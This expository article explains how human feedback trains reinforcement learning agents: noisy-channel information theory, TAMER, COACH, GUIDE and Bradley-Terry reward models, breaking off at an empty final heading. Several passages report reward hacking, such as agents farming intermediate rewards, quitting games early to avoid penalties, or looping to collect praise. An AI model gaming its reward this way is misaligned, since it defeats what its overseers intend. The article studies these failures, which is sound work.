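# Human feedback as a communication channel to reinforcement learning agents

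## The learning agent, the evaluator and the signal between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high score. The agent may be a robot, a character in a simulation or a language model writing a reply. Usually a programmer writes the scoring rule in advance, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. People then steer the agent while it learns by praising or criticising what it does, choosing the better of two attempts, correcting it or switching it off. These signals are called human feedback, and the people who give them are called evaluators.

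Human feedback is a form of communication in which an evaluator who knows what counts as good behaviour conveys that knowledge to an agent using only small, error-prone signals. Engineers developed information theory to study this kind of problem in telegraph and telephone systems, and much of it applies here. Researchers can use it to measure how much information a signal conveys despite errors, which can help them decide how best to use an evaluator's time.

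### The reinforcement learning loop

An agent learns in a loop. At each step it receives an observation of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings change, and the agent receives a number called the reward. It picks its actions using a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network.

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the loop with a thermostat keeping a room at 70°F. The observation is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A rule like this, which assigns a number to behaviour, is called a reward function. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, training makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely, until the policy amounts to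 turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

Suppose the heater adds one degree per step and the room starts at 65°. If the heater stays on, the readings are 65, 66, 67, 68, 69 and the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. A sequence of observations and actions like this is called a trajectory, and a short piece of it is called a clip or segment. The early steps received no reward, but the room could not have reached 68° without them. The agent is therefore trained to get a large total reward over the whole trajectory rather than the largest reward on the next step. Later rewards often count for somewhat less in this total.

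The probability of a given trajectory is a product of alternating factors. Write s for the state of the surroundings (here just the temperature), a for an action and π for the policy:

P(trajectory) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Training can change only the factors marked π. The others belong to the room and its physics.

A language model fits the same scheme in a simpler form. The prompt is the state and the whole reply is the action, even though the model produces it word by word. The complete reply receives one reward. The next prompt comes from a dataset and usually does not depend on the reply, so a trajectory consists of one prompt and one reply. Lambert also notes that the thermostat starts from nothing, while the language model has already learned a great deal from text, and that training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from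 that starting point.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example from a public dataset. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since political positions change. The evaluator preferred the second answer. The evaluator made this judgement without a thermostat-style rule, and a rule that would produce the same judgement would be hard to write.

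### Why people supply the reward

The thermostat is an easy case because its sensor measures what its owner cares about. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward function would have to compute from raw sensor readings how well the robot did the task. A designer can write a simple function that roughly captures the goal, but the robot may then score well without doing what the designer wanted.

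This has happened often enough to have a name, reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and agents that left a game early to avoid losing points. The survey points to care robots and self-driving cars as settings where such behavior would be more serious than in a game.

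A person can often recognise good behaviour without being able to define or perform it. However, the agents that Christiano and colleagues had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to reward directly. Watching a thousand hours at normal speed, forty hours a week, would take nearly six months for one training run. The usual solution is to collect judgements on a small sample of behaviour and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores everything else. Christiano and colleagues used feedback on less than 1% of what their agents did. Training a policy against such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The agent can train without pausing for answers or needing the evaluator there all the time, which Kaufmann and colleagues regard as key to making the method practical.

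### Feedback as a noisy channel

Communication theory goes back to Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which describes every communication system with the same few parts. A source selects a message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, and a channel carries the signal to a receiver, which reconstructs the message for its destination. Noise enters the signal along the way.

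Human feedback fits this diagram fairly well. The source is the goal in the evaluator's head. The signal is whatever the evaluator does to express that goal, such as pressing a button marked "left" or "right", and each recorded judgement is called a label. The receiver is the learning algorithm, which stores what it recovers in the agent's policy. Liu and colleagues describe the same idea statistically, treating feedback as partial observations of a hidden utility, which is how much the evaluator values each possible behaviour.

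*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) splits the human part into two stages, which is useful because they fail in different ways. First, the person forms an inner judgement, H, about the case at hand, based on what they truly want, U. They then express that judgement as an outward signal, Y. The algorithm receives only Y and the context, S, and has to infer the rest.

Suppose a household robot puts away mugs for an owner who wants them undamaged and on the low shelf. The owner watches two short clips and finds the second one gentler, but the camera angle hides a chipped rim, so that information is lost between U and H. The owner then presses "second", which can't convey that the robot was gentler but used the wrong shelf. That information is lost between H and Y, and better video would not recover it, although it would help the owner see the chip.

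Often the channel begins before the evaluator, with another person who writes down the goal. The contractors who judged clips for Christiano and colleagues worked from a task description of one or two sentences, so the goal they had in mind was their own interpretation of that description.

Shannon also separated noise from distortion. Noise is random, so the same message can arrive differently each time, while distortion changes a given message in the same way every time. An evaluator who occasionally hits the wrong key adds noise, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for by assuming that one answer in ten is a random guess. An evaluator who always judges the longer reply to be better adds distortion. Random slips tend to cancel out over many labels, but a constant habit does not. An algorithm can correct for the habit only if the habit is known and has not made two different messages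 look alike. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that much human error is systematic, because evaluators with little time attend to what is quick to check, such as fluency, length and a confident tone.

The comparison with a telephone line has limits. Shannon assumed that a definite message exists and that engineers can design the transmitter. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that there may be no true reward function to transmit when people judge by taste and inconsistently. Engineers also cannot redesign the evaluator, so most of their work goes into the questions, the interface and the decoding.

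### The return path

The agent receives the person's feedback, and its behaviour determines what the person can give feedback on. In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, three processes run side by side. The policy acts and produces trajectories. The system sends pairs of clips from these trajectories to a person, who compares them and records which is better. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, and its new scores change the policy, which changes the next clips.

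A query is a request for a judgement, together with the behaviour to be judged. If the thermostat's policy has never let the room rise above 60°, no query drawn from its behaviour can show an overheated room, so the evaluator's views on overheating don't reach the agent. This is the main reason to distinguish online feedback, which evaluators give on the agent's current behaviour as it learns, from offline feedback, which they gave beforehand on behaviour from another source.

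Metz and colleagues treat communication from agent to person as a separate problem. A complete record of what the agent did may be too much for anyone to take in, while a summary that people can follow leaves things out. They also describe feedback as depending on conditions such as how much the person knows, how tired they are, what the interface displays and how far training has come. The same person may therefore judge the same behaviour differently at different times of day.

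### Bits, entropy and capacity

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Learning the result of a fair coin toss therefore gives you one bit. If the coin has two heads, the result gives you no information because it was certain. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the result gives you, on average, between zero and one bit, since you could have guessed heads and would usually have been right.

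Entropy measures the uncertainty before the report arrives. For a coin that lands heads with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which gives 1 bit for the fair coin, 0 for the two-headed one and 0.47 for the nine-in-ten coin. With more than two outcomes, one adds up −p log₂ p over all of them.

Now let the messenger make mistakes. The information received is the uncertainty you had before the report minus the uncertainty you still have after it. This difference is the mutual information between the coin X and the report Y:

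I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Shannon worked through a case in which 1,000 fair binary symbols are sent each second and 1% arrive wrong. Only 919 bits of information get through each second, fewer than the 990 symbols that arrive correctly, because the receiver cannot tell which symbols are wrong and so every symbol is slightly in doubt. In the extreme case, where the symbols received are unrelated to those sent, half still match by chance but they carry no information.

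| Coin | Messenger's error rate | Uncertainty before (bits) | Uncertainty after (bits) | Information received (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair | 1% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Fair | 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Fair | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Heads 90% of the time | 10% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The messenger in the last row is exactly as reliable as the one in the third and delivers less than half as much, because the result was easy to guess anyway. How much gets through thus depends on the question as well as on the messenger. Channel capacity removes the dependence on the question by taking the best case:

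C = max I(X; Y), over all possible probabilities for X

A messenger who errs 10% of the time in both directions conveys the most information when the coin is fair, which gives a capacity of 0.53 bits per report. Shannon proved that, with a suitable code, information can be sent at any rate up to capacity with as few errors as one likes, and that no code can achieve this at a higher rate. Human evaluators do not use such codes, so capacity is best treated as an upper limit on the information their feedback can carry.

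The entropy of the reports is a poor guide to how much they convey. The messenger with the 50% error rate conveys nothing, yet each report of heads or tails is perfectly unpredictable and so has one full bit of entropy. Xing applies this to human labels. An even split between two replies looks the same whether the replies are equally good or one is much better in a way that hardly anyone noticed.

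With mutual information in hand, Cao's two stages obey a simple rule. The signal cannot carry more about the goal than the narrower stage lets through:

I(U; Y | S) ≤ the smaller of I(U; H | S) and I(H; Y | S)

Suppose an evaluator answers yes-or-no questions whose two answers are equally likely, misjudges one in ten and, independently, presses the wrong button one time in a hundred. The judgment stage alone would pass 0.53 bits per question and the button stage alone 0.92, but together they pass about 0.51. Eliminating the button errors would raise this only to 0.53.

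Cao then derives a minimum error that does not shrink as the number of labels grows, provided the capacity and the number of goals to tell apart stay fixed. This result applies to a model in which the learner gets one signal about each target. When thousands of labels reflect a single stable goal and their errors are independent, however, the information can add up, which is why Xing's limit on learning is a sum over labels.

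### Labels, hours and bits

The amount of feedback an agent needed can mean the number of labels, the hours people spent, or the information the algorithm received, and these measures can diverge widely.

Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues instead used clips one to two seconds long, which their contractors took three to five seconds to judge on average. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, using less than ten times as much human time. A whole experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of a person's attention.

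The information in a label is harder to measure than its price. Xing could estimate it for an experiment with known right answers, in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A label carried about a third of a bit about which bar was closer. Answers took 1.4 seconds on average when the difference was largest and were slowest, at 2.2 seconds, when the two bars were equally close.

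Hurrying evaluators can therefore reduce the information they provide. If both answers to each question are equally likely beforehand, an evaluator who answers every two seconds and errs 25% of the time would supply 30 labels a minute, carrying about 5.7 bits of information. One who takes five seconds per answer and errs 5% of the time would supply only 12 labels a minute, but these would carry about 8.6 bits.

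## Praise and criticism given while the agent acts

Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared clips after the agent had acted. A dog owner gives feedback sooner, saying "good" within a second or so of the dog sitting. Researchers have built agents that learn in a similar way, from a person who watches and presses one key for "good" and another for "bad".

People can easily praise or criticize an agent by pressing keys, but this feedback is hard to interpret. A press does not show which action it refers to, "good" can mean either correct or merely better than before, and most of the time the person presses nothing.

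### Adding praise to the reward

The simplest approach is to turn each press into a number and give it to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as reward. Isbell and colleagues did this with Cobot, a software agent in the online chat room LambdaMOO that learned from many users. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes an agent that Thomaz and Breazeal built in a virtual kitchen, whose reward at each step was the person's signal plus the task's own reward.

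Treating praise as reward causes trouble because the algorithm maximises total reward, while people praise one action at a time without thinking about the total. Suppose a robot should walk to a charging dock five steps away, and its owner gives +1 for each step towards the dock and −0.5 for each step away. Walking straight there earns 5 and ends the task. Stepping forward and back earns 0.5 per pair of steps, so after eleven pairs the robot has earned 5.5, more than it would have earned by walking straight to the dock.

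MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, call such loops positive reward cycles and note that earlier researchers often ran into them. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, give the example of an agent that should patrol the edge of a room. If it gets a reward at each corner and a penalty for crossing the middle, it will learn to loiter at one corner. The robot's owner could prevent the dithering by making the penalty as large as the praise, but that would mean designing a reward function, which feedback was supposed to make unnecessary.

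### TAMER: predicting the evaluator's signal

*TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008) assumes that a person watching the agent has already considered where an action will lead, so the person's signal is a complete judgment of that action. The agent therefore only has to predict which action would please the person most now, without adding up future praise. It learns from the person's signals alone, even if the task has a score.

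At each step, a basic TAMER agent does the following:

1. It describes each available action with a list of numbers called features. In Tetris, these record how placing the falling piece would change things like the column heights and the number of holes.
2. It multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum, Ĥ(s, a), is its prediction of the signal the person would give for action a in state s.
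3. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
4. If the person responds with a signal h, it corrects the weights w in proportion to its error, using a small step size α:

   w ← w + α × (h − Ĥ(s, a)) × features

5. If the person does nothing, it leaves the weights alone.

Suppose the agent predicts feedback of 0.2 for a placement and the person gives −1. The error is −1.2, so the update lowers the prediction for that placement and for others with similar features. Once another placement has a higher prediction, the agent tries it. Criticism therefore makes the agent explore, even though it always picks the action it rates highest. Knox and Stone found this exploration sufficient in both of their test tasks, but they warn that it can fail if the person doesn't know about a better action.

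The last step matters because silence is ambiguous. The person may have looked away, or may have stopped training because the agent is already good enough. If the algorithm counted silence as a score of zero, it would gradually unlearn the behaviour that had satisfied the person. Skipping the update avoids this but discards any information in the silence. MacGlashan and colleagues describe another algorithm, SABL, which estimates how often a particular person gives explicit praise or criticism and can therefore learn from silence too.

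### Working out which action the press was for

In Knox and Stone's version of Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so people could easily respond to each placement. Many tasks are faster, and the agent has moved on by the time a person has seen an action, judged it and pressed a key.

Knox and Stone dealt with this by assuming a probability distribution for the person's reaction delay. Each recent action gets a share of the credit equal to the probability that the person was responding to it. In one of their tasks the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If each action lasted exactly 0.15 seconds and the person pressed a key just as the latest one ended, the credit would divide like this:

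| When the action took place | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 s window | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s before the press | none | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s before | 0.10 s | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s before | 0.15 s | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s before | 0.15 s | 37.5% |

The latest action gets no credit because nobody reacts that quickly. The agent averages the features of the other three actions, weighted by their shares of the credit, and makes one update. Some credit always goes to the wrong action, but if the person is reasonably consistent, the right one should receive the most over many presses.

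### Results in Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five knew artificial intelligence well and four had no computer science background. Each person practised on two agents before training the one that counted. By the third game, these agents cleared 65.89 lines per game on average. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned from the game's score:

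| Method | Lines in game 3 | Lines at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy policy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The last two methods are forms of policy search, which tries out whole policies and keeps the ones that score well. They ended up thousands of times better than TAMER but learned nothing in their first hundred games or more. With human feedback, the agent improved very quickly at first but levelled off at a low score. Knox and Stone suspected that the learning algorithm limited its final performance, since some of the much stronger players used the same kind of linear model. They suggested that the fixed step size may have held the agent back, or that a weighted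 sum of features can describe a good policy but cannot capture a person's feedback accurately.

The fast task was Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley must rock back and forth to build enough speed to climb out. Nineteen people trained agents for it. On average, these agents did better than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for the first five attempts and about as well after that. The algorithm had an advantage because Knox and Stone had tuned its settings for good results over twenty attempts.

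The five best trainers' agents always beat the standard algorithm, while the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than it. Technical knowledge didn't seem to explain the difference, since the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

### The same step, praised and scolded

TAMER's model predicts a person's signal from the situation and the action alone. Knox and Stone suspected that this was too simple, because people expect more as an agent improves, and they chose a learning method that could keep adjusting to new signals. MacGlashan and colleagues tested the assumption directly.

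In one experiment, online workers were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50 and +50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The workers did not know that the dog was following a script. In the first two rounds, some workers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, others a middling dog that took a needlessly long route, and others a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the middling route.

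The researchers looked at the score for the first step of that third round, which was the same for everyone:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Middling | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Individual scores varied a lot, with standard deviations above 20, but the scores after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in the middling and good groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

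Praise and criticism given while the agent acts are policy-dependent, meaning they reflect what the agent usually does as well as what it just did. An algorithm that ignores the agent's earlier behaviour can even mistake praise for criticism, or criticism for praise. This context is easy to obtain because the agent has access to its own policy.

### COACH: praise as a comparison with usual behaviour

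Reinforcement learning already had a quantity that behaves much like the workers' scores. Let V(s) be the total reward the agent can expect from state s if it carries on with its current policy, and let Q(s, a) be the total if it first takes action a and then carries on as usual. The advantage of the action is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the dog's best first step is worth 10, the middling one 6 and the bad one 0. The middling step then has an advantage of 6 − 0 = +6 for a dog that always takes the bad step, and 6 − 10 = −4 for a dog that always takes the best one. This matches the change of sign in the experiment. For a dog that always takes the middling step, the advantage is 0, but people gave that dog −18.3 on average, perhaps to punish a fault it kept repeating. The advantage therefore only approximates the feedback people give.

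MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on it called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. The starting point is a known formula for improving a policy. If ρ is the policy's expected total reward and d(s) measures how often it visits state s, with later visits counting for less, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ is

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a)

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in θ that increases a quantity fastest. Replacing Q with the advantage leaves the result the same. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1 whatever θ is, so the subtracted part vanishes:

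Σₐ ∇π(a | s) V(s) = V(s) × ∇(1) = 0

The agent can't try every action at once. It takes one at a time, choosing each with probability π(a | s), so it divides by that probability to keep common actions from counting too heavily. The last step is to use the person's signal f in place of the advantage:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. Many reinforcement learning systems contain a "critic", which learns to estimate how much better or worse than expected each action went, called the action's advantage. In COACH, a person takes the critic's place. If the person's signals equal the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. But people can only guess the agent's policy from watching it.

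The version for real robots includes two adjustments for timing. First, it matches each signal with what the agent did a fixed number of steps earlier, to allow for reaction time. Second, it keeps a running record of recent actions called an eligibility trace, e, which fades by a factor λ at each step:

e ← λe + ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

One signal can then reinforce a whole series of actions. MacGlashan and colleagues used this version on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The person could press +1, −1 or +4. For +1 and −1, λ (the fraction of the weight kept for each step back in time) was 0.95, so an action one second before the moment matched to the signal got about a fifth of the full weight. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action 30 seconds earlier kept about 90% of its weight, and one press could reward an entire routine.

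With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. In one, the evaluator taught it to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave it +4 feedback. After that, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons. This was more a demonstration than a fair comparison, because the only evaluator was one of the researchers, who deliberately used training strategies that COACH was designed to support.

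### One press, two interpretations

In one case with the same robot, a reward made TAMER behave worse. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever the ball was in view and drive forward if only the cylinder was. The evaluator taught it to stay by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, which added up to a large signal, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still. The evaluator rewarded it with a single press, and it drove forward.

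For example, suppose TAMER's predicted score is 5 for staying and 3 for driving, and its step size is 0.6. Suppose also that COACH has a two-action policy that stays with probability 60%, and its step size is 0.5.

| | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a single +1 | Staying deserves a score of 1 | Staying was better than usual |
| Before the press | Stay 5, drive 3 | Stay 60%, drive 40% |
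| After the press | Stay 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6, drive 3 | Stay 69%, drive 31% |
| Effect | The robot drives forward | The robot is more likely to stay |

COACH's interpretation suits someone who presses a button once to mean "yes, like that". It would be wrong for someone who rates actions out of five, because a 1 is then a poor rating that should make the action less likely.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined how COACH performs when people follow different feedback rules. A person might give the immediate reward for each action, 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one, or the advantage. The researchers found that COACH should work with the advantage but can settle on a poor policy under the other two rules, because it doesn't discount later feedback and so weights distant rewards as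 heavily as immediate ones.

In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. If a reward one step later counts for half, left is worth 4 + 5 = 9 and right is worth 10, so right is better. COACH would choose left because it doesn't discount the later reward and so counts left as 14. Shah and colleagues proposed a variant, E-COACH, that multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ, where γ is the discount per step (0.5 in this example). They proved that E-COACH converges under all three rules.

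Their proofs assume perfectly consistent feedback, and they cite evidence that people don't usually give plain immediate rewards. The problem with correct-or-wrong feedback seems more relevant in practice, since such feedback is a natural way to use two buttons.

### Learning from images

The agents described so far relied on features that researchers had designed by hand. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum of these features with a neural network that predicts the person's signal from the screen of the Atari game Bowling. A large network normally needs far more data than a person can supply by pressing keys, and *Deep TAMER* overcame this problem in two ways.

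Before anyone gave feedback, the researchers trained part of the network to compress two game screens, 51,200 pixel values in all, into 100 numbers. They also stored every feedback signal with the actions it might refer to, and trained the network on these examples repeatedly. The network made an extra update from this store every 10 steps, while people gave a signal about once every 25 steps.

Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play a bowling game, typically giving around 1,000 feedback signals. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after seven minutes, and six of the nine ended up better at the game than their trainers. The original TAMER, using the same images, learned nothing useful in that time. Other deep reinforcement learning systems had scored only 35 to 70 points out of 270, even after days of training. Bowling suits this kind of teaching because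 a bad throw is easy to recognise.

The assumed reaction delay mattered a great deal. Warnell and colleagues got better results by treating all delays from 0.28 to 4 seconds as equally likely than by using a distribution from Knox and Stone's work concentrated below one second. People tended to wait to see how many pins fell, so their signals usually came two to four seconds after the throw. The uniform distribution gives that period about half of the credit, compared with only about 1% under Knox and Stone's. A delay measured in reaction-time experiments can therefore be badly wrong for a task in which people wait for the outcome.

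Arumugam and colleagues made a similar extension of COACH, called Deep COACH, and tested it in the game Minecraft. The agent learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol a room, each from fewer than 100 feedback signals over 10 to 15 minutes. They designed the training so that no action would become much more likely than the others and a few signals would visibly change the agent's behaviour. They reasoned that people give up if their feedback seems to have no effect.

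In the same tests, Deep TAMER sometimes forgot what it had learned and never recovered. It also got stuck turning left and right, because the periods over which it spread credit for successive presses overlapped. Both evaluators had co-written the paper and had slowed the game to give themselves time to react, so these results are weak evidence of how ordinary users would do.

### Why evaluators go quiet

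In Knox and Stone's Tetris study, the amount of feedback per game rose until the third game and then fell sharply, even though the games stayed about the same length. Arumugam and colleagues saw a similar decline with Deep COACH, which received mostly criticism at first and almost no feedback once it was patrolling properly.

If feedback resembles the advantage, it should decline as the agent improves. As the agent learns to choose a good action every time, V(s) approaches Q(s, a) and the advantage shrinks to zero. This is a problem for an algorithm that treats praise as ordinary reward, because its reward falls as its behaviour improves. The researchers who built Cobot reported difficulties with declining feedback.

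MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness could produce the same decline. Most of the Tetris evaluators had stopped by the end of the fifth game, but they said this was because they didn't think they could make the agent any better. They had given up on further progress, so their silence didn't mean that they approved of every move.

People also give less feedback when they are busy. Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, had 13 people train a simulated robot arm by pressing keys for reward and punishment. In one condition, they also had to send the robot a control signal by flexing their wrist. They gave less feedback when doing both, but the quality of their control didn't decline significantly.

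Some people give no feedback. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment comparing volunteered feedback with feedback the system asked for. Of the 48 people who completed the experiment, four never pressed either feedback button, and the researchers had to exclude them.

### Continuous scores from fifty people

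In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid gaps in feedback altogether. Evaluators moved a mouse pointer up and down a scale while watching the agent, which gave it a score at every step. But if an evaluator looked away and left the pointer in place, the agent would keep receiving an outdated score.

Fifty people with no training in the method took part, compared with fewer than ten in most earlier studies. They guided agents in a bowling game and two maze games, one about finding treasure and one about catching an opponent. The researchers shifted the participants' scores back by a fixed delay, two seconds for bowling and one second for the mazes, and added them to the game's own reward.

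This returns to the kitchen agent's approach and its risk of reward cycles. The maze games offer some protection because they subtract 1 point per step. If the evaluator's score can't exceed 1, even constant praise for wandering can at most cancel that penalty.

Ten minutes of feedback raised the success rate in the mazes by up to 30% over the same algorithm without a person. The agents also did much better than those trained with a version of Deep TAMER, but that comparison is uneven because the Deep TAMER agents learned only from the person's feedback, not from the game's reward. While the person gave scores, a second network learned to predict them, and its predictions then replaced the person's scores for another ten minutes. People who did well on tests of skills such as mentally rotating shapes tended to train better agents.

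Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed the recorded scores of these fifty people and found that the same person sometimes gave very different scores to nearly identical moments at least 100 steps apart. They attribute this to changing standards, with people rewarding exploration early on and later expecting the agent to head for the goal. Lapses of attention could produce a similar pattern.

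People can also rate inconsistently when they aren't giving feedback live. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips from a fixed collection, so they weren't watching an agent improve. They still often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar scores in the task.

Ji and Chen addressed this by using only the differences between scores given close together. They took ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, and recorded which moment the person had rated higher in each of the 45 possible pairs. If two scores differed by less than 5% of the scale, they counted the pair as a tie. A person's standards are unlikely to change much in five seconds, so their effect largely cancels out when two scores are compared. Ji and Chen then trained a reward model on the comparisons to guide the agent after the person had left.

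For the 15 people with the best test results, comparing nearby scores worked better than predicting the raw scores in all three games. For all fifty people, it did slightly worse in the treasure game. The comparison can correct for a shifting standard, but not for careless scoring.

Ji and Chen got their best results by training a separate model for each person and letting all fifty models vote on every comparison. In both maze games, agents trained on these votes beat agents trained on a reward that experts designed by hand. Voting worked well because everyone wanted the agent to find the treasure or catch the opponent, so disagreements were mostly errors. If the evaluators had wanted different things, voting would have hidden real disagreement.

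## Comparisons between behaviours and the reward model learned from them

Ji and Chen derived comparisons from scores people had already given, whereas Christiano and colleagues had asked evaluators to watch two short clips and choose the better one. The evaluators did not have to score either clip or keep up with a moving agent, and the algorithm did not have to infer which action a key press referred to.

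### Three processes at once

The policy acts, a person compares pairs of clips of its behaviour, and the reward model trains on the answers, all at the same time. For each pair, the person answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".

Because the reward model keeps changing, the same behaviour can earn different rewards at different times. The researchers therefore chose reinforcement learning algorithms that work well when rewards change.

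In the Atari experiments in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", people compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained policy before training began, and were then asked for comparisons at a gradually falling rate. The early comparisons gave the reward model a starting point, and the later ones covered situations that only a better agent reaches.

The researchers instructed contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen". For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, that meant moving to the right, with height as the tie-breaker. For Atari, contractors first played the game for five minutes. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score so the agent could not read it. They also hid the ends of episodes, because an episode that ended whenever the robot fell would reveal that falling matters.

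### From choices to rewards

The policy needs a reward for every step, but the person only says which clip is better. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. It estimates the strength of competitors from the results of their contests, much as chess ratings do. Here the competitors are clips, and a clip's strength R is the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

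If the sums are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. The larger the gap, the closer it gets to certainty. Training adjusts the reward model to make the answers people gave as likely as possible, by minimising this loss over all pairs:

loss = − [μ_A ln P(A preferred) + μ_B ln P(B preferred)]

If the person chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. For a tie, both are ½. The system discards pairs marked "can't tell".

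Suppose two Hopper clips are three steps long (the real ones had 15 to 60 steps). The reward model predicts rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for clip A and 0.1, −0.1 and 0 for clip B, so the sums are 1 and 0. The predicted chance that the person prefers A is e / (e + 1), or 73%. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person chooses A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if they choose B.

The less expected the answer, the larger the correction. After the answer "A", training pushes A's sum up and B's down with a strength of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. After the answer "B", it pushes the other way with a strength of 0.73. Every step in a clip gets the same push, because the label does not show which moment decided the choice. If the preferred clip contains a good hop and a stumble, training also raises the reward for the stumble. Correcting this requires other pairs in which a stumble appears without the hop.

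Comparisons do not determine the overall level of the reward. Adding 5 to the reward for every step would raise both behaviours' total rewards by the same amount and leave the predicted preferences unchanged. The researchers therefore rescaled the rewards to a fixed average and spread before training the policy on them.

### Allowing for careless answers

The plain formula treats mistakes on easy pairs as almost impossible, but people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction to

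P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.1 × ½

This has little effect on close calls and a large one on obvious pairs. The table shows what happens when the reward model favours clip A and the person answers "B":

| A's lead in predicted reward | Chance of "B", plain formula | Chance of "B", with allowance | Push towards B, plain formula | Push towards B, with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 29% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
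| 6 | 0.25% | 5.2% | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 0.0006% | 5.0% | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

If the formula for fitting the reward model makes no allowance for labelling mistakes, one mistake on a pair where the better behaviour is obvious affects the model as much as any label can. With an allowance, such a mistake has little effect, but so does a correct label when the model is confidently wrong.

### Standing in for the evaluator

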